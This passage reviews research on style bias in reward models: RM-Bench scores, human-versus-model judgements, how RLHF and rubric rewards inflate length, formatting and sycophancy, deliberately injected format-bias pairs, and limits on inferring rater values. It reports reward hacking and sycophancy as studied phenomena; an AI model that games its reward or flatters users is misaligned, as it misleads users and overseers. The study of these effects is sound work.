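RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. For general questions, the researchers had GPT-4o add factual errors to its own correct answers, and people checked that the errors were there. For mathematics and coding, GPT-4o answered each prompt several times, and the researchers used answer keys and automatic tests to pick one right and one wrong answer. For safety prompts, the better answer either refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one that sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

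Most of the original answers were detailed and had markdown formatting. GPT-4o removed the formatting to make a plain version, then summarised that to make a concise one. Comparing every version of the better answer with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons for each prompt:

| | Wrong answer, concise | Wrong answer, detailed | Wrong answer, detailed with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
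| Correct answer, concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Correct answer, detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Correct answer, detailed with markdown | easy | easy | normal |

In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the richer style. A reward model whose scores didn't depend on style would do about equally well on all three kinds of comparison. If it always scored the richer style higher, whatever the content, it would get every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong.

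These are three of the results from 2024:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork's model had the highest overall score of the nearly 40 tested, but it did worse than chance on the hard comparisons, as did 12 others in the top 20. On hard mathematics comparisons, Skywork's model was right only 28.4% of the time.

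Style explains only some of these errors. Skywork's model also chose the wrong answer in 25% of normal comparisons, where the styles matched and it presumably missed the mistake. Its accuracy fell by another 28 points when the wrong answer had the richer style, which is a better measure of the effect of style.

A high score on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the richer style, does not prove good judgement either. A model that always picked the plainer answer would score 100% on these and zero on the easy comparisons, where the correct answer has the richer style. SOLAR did better on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones, so it leaned towards plainer answers.

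### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Many later reward models still do poorly on the hard comparisons. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a widely used public collection of preference pairs. Averaged over five training runs, it scored 87.6% on easy comparisons and 42.4% on hard ones. The hard score was 96.9% for refusing harmful requests, but 29.9% for general questions, 29.1% for coding and 21.4% for mathematics. Style apparently matters most where the mistake is hard to find, as Xing's account of attention would predict for raters.

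Reweighting the training pairs raised the hard score to 56.6%, but the easy score fell to 73.6% and the normal score hardly changed. The new model relied less on style without getting better at spotting mistakes. The researchers used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to test the model, so 56.6% is not an independent result.

Better training data can raise reward models' scores on RM-Bench. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models on 26 million pairs that people and language models had checked. Averaged over easy, normal and hard comparisons, a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 74.4%, and one of the models with 8 billion scored 82.6%. An earlier Skywork model with 8 billion parameters scored 64.7%.

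In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured five reward models of various ages and found hard scores between 44.6% and 60.0%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series scored highest. That series was trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so the loss itself does not force a reward model below chance. Comparing scores across papers requires care, however, because two of the five models, InternLM2-7B and RM-Mistral-7B, scored 58.3% and 44.6% in *BiasReducer* but 45.1% and 34.9% in the original RM-Bench results. One possible cause is a difference in how the scores were averaged. The official score weights the four domains equally, although mathematics has four times as many prompts as general chat, so pooling all the prompts would give a different figure.

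*RightDiff* (2026) gives RM-Bench scores only as an average over the difficulty levels, which can hide a large change in how a model treats style. In the reweighting experiment, the overall score fell from 66.9% to 66.4%, while the easy and hard scores each moved by 14 points.

Liu, Miao and colleagues also collected pairs from Chatbot Arena in which the visitor voted for the response with the less appealing style. The five reward models scored the visitor's choice higher in only 20% to 51% of these pairs. The Skywork model with the best hard score did so in only 23%, so doing well on one test of style bias does not guarantee doing well on another. But choosing pairs this way also picks out many unusual or careless votes, and a reward model that perfectly matched the average visitor's preferences would do badly on those too.

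### Asking people about the same pairs

RM-Bench checks reward models' choices against an answer key. It can't show whether raters would have made the same mistakes, because no raters judged the hard comparisons. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) asked both people and models to judge pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. The features were length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (here, agreeing with the user too readily).

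For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to add the feature, and rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites, rather than the first rewrite with the original, so any side effects of rewriting, such as a smoother style, should appear in both.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Online workers in the United States and Britain judged four of the features. They earned about $15 an hour and had to explain their choices. Three of the researchers judged vagueness, because those questions needed specialist knowledge. Four reward models, all trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, also scored the pairs.

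The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases on average. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so on average people slightly disliked the features that the models tended to choose.

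Disagreement between models and people varied widely around the average, depending on the feature. For structure, they disagreed in only about 13% to 15% of pairs, because both strongly preferred the structured version, which the models chose 89.5% of the time. For jargon, they disagreed in more than half of pairs. Two judges choosing independently, one picking the jargon version 47.5% of the time and the other 20.9%, would disagree in 49% of pairs, so the models' choices about jargon had little or no relation to people's.

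Some disagreement between reward models and people would remain even without bias, because with only three judges per pair, a second panel would sometimes reach a different majority. On sycophancy, people were about evenly divided and the reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, yet the two disagreed in 40.6% of pairs. This kind of chance variation explains the results for length and jargon less well, because there the models favoured the rewritten version far more often than people did. Language models acting as judges also differed from people on sycophancy, choosing the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time.

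The rewrites may not have isolated each feature perfectly. In one example of vagueness, the specific answer is ordinary prose, while the vague one is organised as a series of labelled topics. A reward model that preferred the vague answer might have been responding to its structure rather than its vagueness.

### From labels to scores

Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that training magnifies small imbalances in the labels. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, the structured answer was chosen in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had structure, and the answer with jargon was chosen in 54.4% of the pairs where only one had jargon.

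These figures are compatible with magnification but don't demonstrate it. A reward model that exactly fits a 65.5% majority still ranks the structured answer first whenever the answers are otherwise equal, so it could choose that answer 89.5% of the time without magnifying the raters' preference. Researchers would need to measure the score gaps to detect magnification. An average gap of 0.64 would match the labels, while a gap of 1.5 would mean the model predicts that 82% of raters will choose the structured answer.

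The training labels slightly favoured jargon, but the new raters chose it in only about a fifth of pairs. The reward models may disagree with the new raters simply because they learned from those labels. Jargon may also have accompanied real expertise in the training data, whereas it added nothing in the rewritten pairs.

The preferences for length and vagueness are harder to explain. Both features correlated with the training labels about as much as with the new raters' choices, and the new raters mostly rejected the longer versions. If the labels didn't favour longer or vaguer answers, a reward model must have picked up the preference some other way. It might have learned to score highly something that often accompanies length, such as structure or a wider range of topics, or the preference might come from the language model it was built on.

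Other datasets do favour length. In a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues, cited by Wang, Donoway and Murfet, the longer answer was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs across several public datasets. Reward models trained on such data produced scores that correlated strongly with length. This is also weaker evidence than it looks that reward models magnify the raters' preference. Individual labels vary with the rater and the moment, while a reward model gives an answer the same score every time, so length would correlate more strongly with the scores than with the labels even if the model had learned the raters' average preference exactly.

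It is also unclear how many of the labels came from people. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the chosen answers in the training sample as human-preferred, but the Skywork collection combines datasets made in different ways. In one, magpie_ultra, an instruction-tuned model wrote every chosen answer and a base model wrote every rejected one, so no rater compared them. Another, OffsetBias, consists of pairs that researchers constructed to counteract style bias. The 65.5% figure therefore doesn't measure how often raters chose structured answers.

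Labels assigned by a fixed rule, without judging the answers, can also favor a style. An instruction-tuned model probably uses lists and headings more often than a base model does, so a rule that always marks the instruction-tuned model's answer as better would reward that formatting. In Wang, Donoway and Murfet's analysis, the magpie_ultra pairs tended to improve a reward model's performance on easy comparisons more than on normal or hard ones. One would expect this if the pairs taught the model to rely on style as well as content.

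Reward models also score the rejected answer higher in many of the pairs they were trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared a small reward model before and after training on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The model scored the chosen answer higher in 57% of pairs before training and 74% afterwards. In the other 26%, the trained model scored the rejected answer higher. These included 8% of all pairs, in which the model had scored the chosen answer higher before training.

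Disagreement of this size does not show that the reward model was wrong. Some of the labels it contradicted may be mistakes that it was right not to copy. GPT-4 Turbo judged the same pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness, and in 73% of them it could not choose between the two answers. Where the reward model disagreed with the label both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label only 34% of the time. Raters also disagree with each other. If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, as in OpenAI's summary study, and every pair is equally contentious, then 84% of raters choose the more popular answer. A reward model that always ranked that answer first would still contradict 16% of the labels.

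Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs, then looked at those where the answers' helpfulness and harmlessness seemed unchanged. On these pairs, the reward model's agreement with the labels dropped to 71%. Tone had a small effect. When the chosen answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the rejected one were 1.13 times as high.

### Which biases remain in strong reward models

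The newest reward models still have some of the old biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four models at or near the top of a public leaderboard and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. For school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct answer of about 171 words, and then with a correct answer padded to about 477 words.

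The older model picked the correct answer more often when it was long. Several of the newer models picked it more often when it was short, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their makers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. In Xing's terms, the bonus b for a long answer had become negative, which can reverse the ranking of a pair just as a positive bonus can.

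Confident wording had a more consistent effect. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the hedge. This preference penalises a policy for admitting doubt even when it is appropriate.

The models also favoured wrong answers suggested by the user. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion to questions where a model had scored the right answer highest, the models switched to the suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. In multiple-choice questions, accuracy also depended on the correct option's position in the list.

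Fein and colleagues also measured how probable each answer was under one language model compared with a group of others, which captures that model's way of writing rather than how ordinary the text is. The correlation with reward was weak, about 0.1 on average, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Some reward models scored a given language model's style higher and others scored it lower. This shows that a reward model can respond to whose writing an answer resembles, which is different from the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues measured in raters.

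*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models choose answers that fit a user's values or the user's preferred style. It gave six reward models and language-model judges descriptions of imaginary users, covering each user's moral and cultural views and preferred style. Without a description, the reward models leaned towards verbose and confident answers. Even with a description, when one answer matched the user's views and the other matched the user's preferred style, the models tended to choose the one that matched the style. This is a weaker test than RM-Bench of whether style makes models prefer the worse answer, because the answers were synthetic and whether views should outweigh style depends partly on what the user wants.

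### The labels or the language model underneath

A reward model starts as a language model, so it may have some of its preferences before it is trained on any labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The underlying language models had the same leanings.

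To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues trained a Llama and a Gemma model on the same labels with the same settings. The gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. The gap largely closed when the models were trained on about 100,000 pairs or more, but in another experiment, a model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after training on that many pairs.

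This is strong evidence that reward models can inherit preferences, but Christian and colleagues tested values in one-word answers, not length or layout. One result hints at a difference in formatting preferences. When they compared the small Gemma and Llama models directly, the markdown marker for bold text distinguished Gemma more than any other word or symbol, including "love". If reward models inherited this difference as well, those built on Gemma should be more easily swayed by formatting than those built on Llama.

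Wang, Donoway and Murfet's results allow a rough check, because they trained four language models on the same Skywork pairs:

| Language model underneath | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.8% | 41.5% | 44 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% | 42.4% | 45 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.7% | 44.3% | 43 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 46.6% | 40 points |

The Gemma models have slightly larger gaps, but most of the gap is common to all four models. Making the model more than ten times larger hardly changed the gap. The shared training pairs are an obvious explanation, though all four may also have learned, from similar text, that good answers tend to be long and well formatted.

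In the reweighting experiment, changing only the weights of the training pairs raised the hard score by 14 to 16 points in the three Gemma models. The same weights, which were calculated for Gemma 2 9B, raised it by only 3 points in Llama. The effect of a training pair therefore seems to depend on the language model that learns from it, so it may be impossible to assign a fixed share of the bias to each source.

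Fein and colleagues' results on deference to users also suggest that training data can matter more than the starting model. Two of the reward models they tested were built on Llama 3.1 8B but trained on different data. Skywork's favoured the user's wrong suggestion 31% of the time, and the Allen Institute for AI's did so 58% of the time, a difference of 27 points. Skywork's model built on Qwen3 8B, with training data from the same source as its Llama model, did so 24% of the time, 7 points less than the Llama model. But this comparison covers only one bias and three models, and the two developers' training methods may have differed in other ways.

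A cleaner experiment would train several language models on each of several sets of labels and measure the gap between easy and hard comparisons for every combination. One set should contain every pair twice, with the two answers' styles swapped and the label always following the content. Style would then carry no information about which answer is better, so any remaining style preference would have to come from the language model or the training process. Testing the models at intervals during training would also help, because an inherited preference should be strongest early and then fade, as the preference for "love" or "freedom" did, while a preference learned from labels should grow.

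Researchers would need one more comparison to separate raters' habits from other faults in the labels. They could ask raters to judge a sample of the magpie_ultra pairs without telling them which model wrote each answer, then train one reward model on the raters' choices and another on the original labels. If only the model trained on the original labels favoured structured wrong answers, the bias would have come from the way the dataset was built.

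## What happens when a language model is trained against the biased score?

A reward model may score answers with lists only slightly too high, yet a policy trained on its scores can end up writing lists almost every time. Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers contain a list, and the reward model adds 0.2 to their scores, the bonus that fits a 55–45 split among raters. The optimal policy again weights each answer by e^(score/λ), so training multiplies the odds of a list by e^(0.2/λ):

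| Penalty λ | Answers with a list |
|---|---|
| Before training | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 76% |
| 0.04 | 98% |

A list raises the score every time, so only the penalty for diverging from the starting model limits how often the policy writes one. Nothing in this training makes the policy match the raters' 55–45 split.

### The covariance condition

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a feature more common. They were interested in agreement with a user's mistaken belief, but their theorem covers any feature that one can measure in an answer. Let g be the amount of the feature, such as the number of words, or 1 for an answer with a list and 0 for one without. Let w be the weight e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score. The trained policy's average g is the starting model's average of g × w, divided by its average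 w. Subtracting the starting average of g gives:

change in average g = Cov(g, w) / average w

The covariance, Cov, is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to have higher weights. All these averages are over the starting model's answers to one prompt. When λ is large compared with the differences in score, w is close to 1 + r/λ, and the formula becomes:

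change in average g ≈ Cov(g, r) / λ

To first order, then, a feature grows if it covaries with the learned reward among the answers the starting model already writes. For a feature that is either present or absent, with starting share p, this is:

change in share ≈ p(1 − p) × (average score with it − average score without it) / λ

In the example with λ at 1, the formula gives an increase of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 4.2 percentage points, close to the exact 4.4. At λ = 0.04, it predicts lists in 135% of answers, so the formula works only for weak training.

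Under strong training, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose answers without a list all score 0, while 99% of answers with a list score −0.1 and the other 1% score 2. Answers with a list score lower on average, and training at λ = 1 makes them slightly rarer. Stronger training, at λ = 0.25, makes the rare high-scoring answers so much more common that the share of answers with a list rises from 30% before training to 93%.

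The condition also shows how a rater's default reaches the policy. If the score is βR* + b, the covariance has two parts:

Cov(g, r) = β × Cov(g, R*) + Cov(g, b)

Growth in length is therefore not in itself evidence of bias, since better content can produce it too.

Substituting R* for g gives the effect on quality. To first order, quality falls only if the covariance between b and R* is negative and larger in size than β times the variance of R*. If β is 0.5 and the standard deviations of R* and b are 1 and 0.8, quality falls only when their correlation is below about −0.63. Weak training against a biased score will therefore often improve answers while making them longer or more heavily formatted.

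Raters must prefer a feature strongly enough, as well as often enough, to produce a positive average score gap. Suppose they prefer the answer with a list by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it by 95 to 5 in the tenth. The average log odds of preferring the list are (9 × 0.20 − 2.94)/10, or −0.11. Shapira and colleagues prove that if raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average score gap has the same sign as the average log odds, so here the reward model would give answers with lists lower scores on average.

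The researchers tested the condition on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average in roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then used best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As n grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others. The score gaps predicted whether agreement would rise or fall even though the researchers had measured them on a different model's answers.

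### Why format changes before content

The factor p(1 − p) helps explain why training tends to change format first. Suppose the starting model solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts, and the score is 0.5 higher for a correct solution and 0.2 higher for a list. With λ = 1, the share of responses with lists rises by 4.4 percentage points and the share with correct solutions by only 0.6, even though the bonus for correctness is larger.

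With λ at 0.1, the optimal policy would solve the problem 60% of the time. But real training can make correct solutions more likely only after the model has sampled some. In a sample of eight answers, there is a 94% chance that some have a list and some don't, but only an 8% chance that any is correct. Training therefore gets a signal about lists from nearly every prompt, but rarely gets one about correctness.

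### How much of the reward gain was length?

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), the founding study of this problem, Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama 7B. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the usual reinforcement-learning method for language models, with λ set to 0.04. Their comparisons came from three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, labelled by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs in which a model wrote both answers, one from a prompt for a good answer and the other from a prompt for a bad one.

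To separate the effect of length from other effects, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared average scores before and after training within each band. They also trained policies without a reward model, using a reward that was highest at a target length and fell as answers got shorter or longer than that.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
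| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain found at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. Only 2% of the gain was found at equal length, though this figure is uncertain because answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length, which left few length bands to compare. With λ at 0.12, lengths stayed closer together, and the share was still only 15%. The larger share on Stack may partly reflect a limit on answer length, which the starting model's answers had nearly reached.

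The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one, but the judges were language models imitating human raters, and they may have favoured length themselves. But they did not simply pick the longer answer. When Singhal and colleagues chose the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the WebGPT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. Answers from the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully.

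Among eight answers to the same WebGPT prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score (their covariance on a standard scale) averaged 0.72. The reward model had learned little from most of its training pairs and gave the two answers in each of those pairs nearly equal scores. When the scores differed widely, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in most of the pairs the model got badly wrong.

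### One format bias from labels to policy

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced bold text and lists from the labels to the trained policy. In votes from Chatbot Arena, lists appeared in 39% of preferred answers and 32% of rejected ones, while bold text appeared in 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of rejected ones. The gap for bold text was wider in GPT-4's choices on the AlpacaEval benchmark, where it appeared in 43% of preferred answers and 17% of rejected ones.

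Better answers might use more formatting, so the researchers removed each formatting feature from 200 answers and had models compare the versions with and without it. With ties counted as half a win, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 76% of the time. One reward model chose bold text 95.5% of the time, and another only 37.5%. No people judged these pairs, so the votes are the only evidence of a human preference.

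The researchers then deliberately created a bias. They removed every answer with the feature from a set of comparisons and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose lists 51% of the time, almost exactly neutral. Next they added pairs of answers that differed only in whether they had a list, and always labelled the one with the list as better. With about 100 of these pairs, or 0.14% of the data, the reward model chose lists 71.5% of the time. At 0.7%, it chose them 77.5% of the time. With the same proportion of pairs favouring bold text, it chose bold 88% of the time, up from 57.5%.

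So few pairs were enough partly because the added labels were unanimous, the paired answers had the same content, and the remaining data contained no lists or bold text to contradict them. Ordinary labels are noisier, so the same number would probably have less effect.

Zhang and colleagues used best-of-n selection with a reward model biased towards bold text and lists. As n grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both features also became more common under the reward model trained without the added pairs, so deleting formatted examples had not removed the bias.

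Training had a larger effect. The researchers started from a version of Llama 3 8B that hardly ever used bold text, and trained it against the reward model biased towards both features. In the offline version of direct preference optimisation, the starting model wrote all the answers before training. In the online version, the model being trained wrote new answers in each of three rounds, which the reward model scored. In PPO, the reward model also scores new answers as training proceeds.

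| | Bold text | Lists | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline preference training | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Online preference training | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

The covariance condition explains why new answers matter. When 0.4% of answers contain bold text, p(1 − p) is 0.004, so one round of training has little variation to act on. Once bold text reaches 4%, p(1 − p) is about ten times as large. The online version also measured its penalty in each round from the latest policy rather than from the original model. In the ideal case, three such rounds have the same effect as one round with a third of the penalty, so the weaker penalty may account for part of the difference.

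The adjusted win rates rose as formatting increased, but GPT-4 judged the answers, and it also favours bold text. Scores on school mathematics changed little, from 76.9% for the starting model to between 73.6% and 80.5% after training.

### Length growth in newer training

Answers still grow longer under newer training methods. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on a learned reward using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This method samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The model's answers to a set of difficult user requests doubled in average length, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

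Not all growth in length comes from raters. Many models now train on mathematics or code, where a program checks the final answer, and they often learn to write long chains of reasoning. Li and colleagues attribute this growth to inefficient reasoning rather than to a reward model's bias. The covariance condition still applies, with correctness as the reward. *Cliff* (2026) finds that GRPO encourages longer answers only when correct answers are longer than incorrect ones.

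The training questions can determine whether a model's answers get longer or shorter. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), a model's answers got longer when it trained on two sets of problems together, but much shorter when it trained on only one of them. According to the same study, some training losses also favour a particular length, whatever the reward.

### Rewards from written rubrics

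Answers can also grow longer without a reward model trained on human preferences. For questions without a checkable answer, some developers now write a rubric for each prompt, which is a list of weighted criteria. A language model called a verifier checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with a rubric-based reward. The model's answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

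The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. An extra paragraph may meet another criterion and is rarely penalised, so reward rises with length. During training, among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria rewarding content tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while the criteria penalising content showed no relationship with length. The answers that met more of the rewarding criteria also contained more false claims because they made more claims overall, but the proportion of false claims was no higher.

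Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and they trained each model only once. The judges that worked without the rubric were also language models. They were told to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one, which may have widened the gap between the two verdicts.

Training on rubrics does not always lengthen answers. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on rubrics for following instructions cut average length from 1,097 to 733 tokens on held-out prompts, though length showed no clear trend during training. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that answers shrank from 683 tokens to 364 with its own health rubrics and to 425 with rubrics written by people. Both starting models wrote fairly long answers, so they may have had more padding to lose.

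The qualities a reward leaves out seem to matter more than whether it comes from a rubric. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) compared rewards for answering questions from source documents. Rewarding only rubric coverage made answers cover more points, but the sources supported far fewer of their statements. Rewarding only supported statements had the opposite effect, and in early runs one model's answers quickly became very short, since a model that writes less makes fewer unsupported statements. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers shrank almost to nothing under ordinary GRPO, but grew without limit under a rubric-based reward when the researchers removed its length penalty.

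Developers can check for this before training by sampling several answers to each prompt from the starting model, scoring them, and seeing whether the longer ones score higher. The result predicts only the first training steps, so they would need to repeat the check on the model's new answers as training continues.

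## Can more labels separate the default from deliberative value?

Even if engineers collected enough labels to know exactly how often raters choose each answer in every pair, they couldn't tell how much of each choice came from the default and how much from deliberative value. Xing proves this in a few lines.

Let ℓ be the observed log odds of choosing A over B. Give the answers any values v, however absurd, and pick any attention multiplier β that is zero or more. Then set the default for the pair to:

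η = ℓ − β × ( v(A) − v(B) )

With the default set this way for every pair, η + β × ( v(A) − v(B) ) equals ℓ, so the made-up values reproduce the raters' choices exactly.

In the earlier example, 43% of raters chose A, which corresponds to log odds of −0.3. Several stories fit:

| Story | R*(A) − R*(B) | β | Default η | Log odds of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better, but raters like B's format | 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
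| B is better, and format has no effect | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| B is far better, but few raters notice | −6 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.3 |
| The answers are equally good, but raters like B's format | 0 | any | −0.3 | −0.3 |

A reward model that scores B higher has ranked the pair correctly if B is the better answer and wrongly if A is, but the labels are the same in both cases.

Restrictions on the default help only if they are severe. If attention is equal across pairs and each answer has its own fixed bonus b from the default, the labels determine only the sum βR* + b, and each new answer adds another unknown bonus. If there is no default, the labels show which answer is better but not by how much, as in the earlier examples about the sky and the medicine.

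### Inferring what an irrational agent wants

The same difficulty arises in inferring anyone's goals from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, supposed that an observer already knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer wants to split this behaviour into a reward, meaning what the person wants, and a planner, meaning how the person turns wants into actions, mistakes included. Any reward fits the behaviour, because a planner can always ignore the reward and produce the same behaviour anyway.

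Choosing the simplest explanation of raters' choices may not reveal what they value, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any. For example, raters might want nothing and choose by a fixed list, always choose what they want, or always choose the opposite of what they want. A realistic explanation would probably be longer, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. This last point is an informal argument, and any measure of simplicity depends on the language used for the description.

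Ordinary reward-model training nearly assumes that raters want what they choose, apart from random noise. Xing requires β to be non-negative, which rules out raters who seek the worse answer. Armstrong and Mindermann call such restrictions normative assumptions, because they can't be inferred from observed behaviour alone. Experiments on raters need these assumptions too, because an experiment only produces more behaviour. For example, changing an answer's layout reveals a bias only if we assume that the new layout makes the answer no better or worse.

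Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested one such assumption in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They simulated agents moving around a grid towards rewards, with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. A neural network had to learn how the agents planned and then infer which rewards they were seeking. The researchers scored each method by how much of the maximum reward someone could earn by acting on its inferences.

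The network scored 89.5% on average when it was given the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. It scored 86.4% when it was given no rewards but training started from the assumption that the agents planned well. With neither the rewards nor that assumption, it scored 2.6%. Assuming that the agents were rational apart from random noise gave 79.7%, so learning their biases helped somewhat.

The network also planned imperfectly. For agents with no bias, it scored about 87%, compared with 98.1% for an exact planning model. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the gain from learning the biases. They also assumed that an agent has the same biases in every task, which may not hold for a rater who moves from poems to medical questions.

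### The cost of low attention

Low attention increases the number of labels an analyst needs, even when there is no default. Suppose the analyst knows that two answers differ in deliberative value by δ, but not which is better. The log odds that a rater chooses A are then either βδ or −βδ, and the analyst has to work out which from the labels.

Xing measures how well a label distinguishes the two possibilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is at most (βδ)²/2. Divergences add up over independent labels. If the analyst is to be wrong with probability at most α, whichever answer is better, the total has to reach at least 2(1 − 2α)². The number of labels n must therefore satisfy:

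n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (βδ)²

To keep the error rate at or below 5% when βδ is 0.1, the analyst needs at least 4 × 0.9² / 0.1² = 324 labels. Halving attention quadruples this minimum to 1,296.

These are minimums for any method. A simple majority vote needs about 1,080 labels when βδ is 0.1, because raters then choose the better answer only 52.5% of the time.

In the earlier example of a missing drug interaction, δ was 4 and β was 0.05, so βδ is 0.2. A majority vote would need about 270 labels to pick the complete answer with 95% reliability. At two minutes each, those labels would take nine hours. If one rater looked up the interaction and this raised β to 1, that rater's label alone would be right 98% of the time.

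Xing extends the limit to cases where engineers use earlier labels to decide which pair to show next. Careful selection can't make up for raters' inattention and can even backfire. Analysts often treat evenly split pairs as the most informative to label, which is correct under the standard Bradley–Terry model. But raters also split evenly when they see no difference, and their labels then contain no information about quality.

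### Swapping the formats

An experiment can distinguish some of the explanations in the table. Suppose raters compare the same two answers again, but A now has B's familiar format and B has A's plain one. If A is better by one unit and the format adds 0.8, the log odds of choosing A rise from −0.3 to 1.3, and A's share rises from 43% to 79%. The effect of content is the average of the two log odds, 0.5, and the effect of format is half the difference between them, 0.8. If B is better and format has no effect, A's share is 43% both times.

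This design assumes that rewriting changes only the layout and that layout has no value under the intended criterion. If headings help a patient find the right dose, a preference for them is partly good judgement. Layout might also change β by making a mistake easier to spot. The average would still indicate the better answer, but half the difference would no longer measure the default alone.

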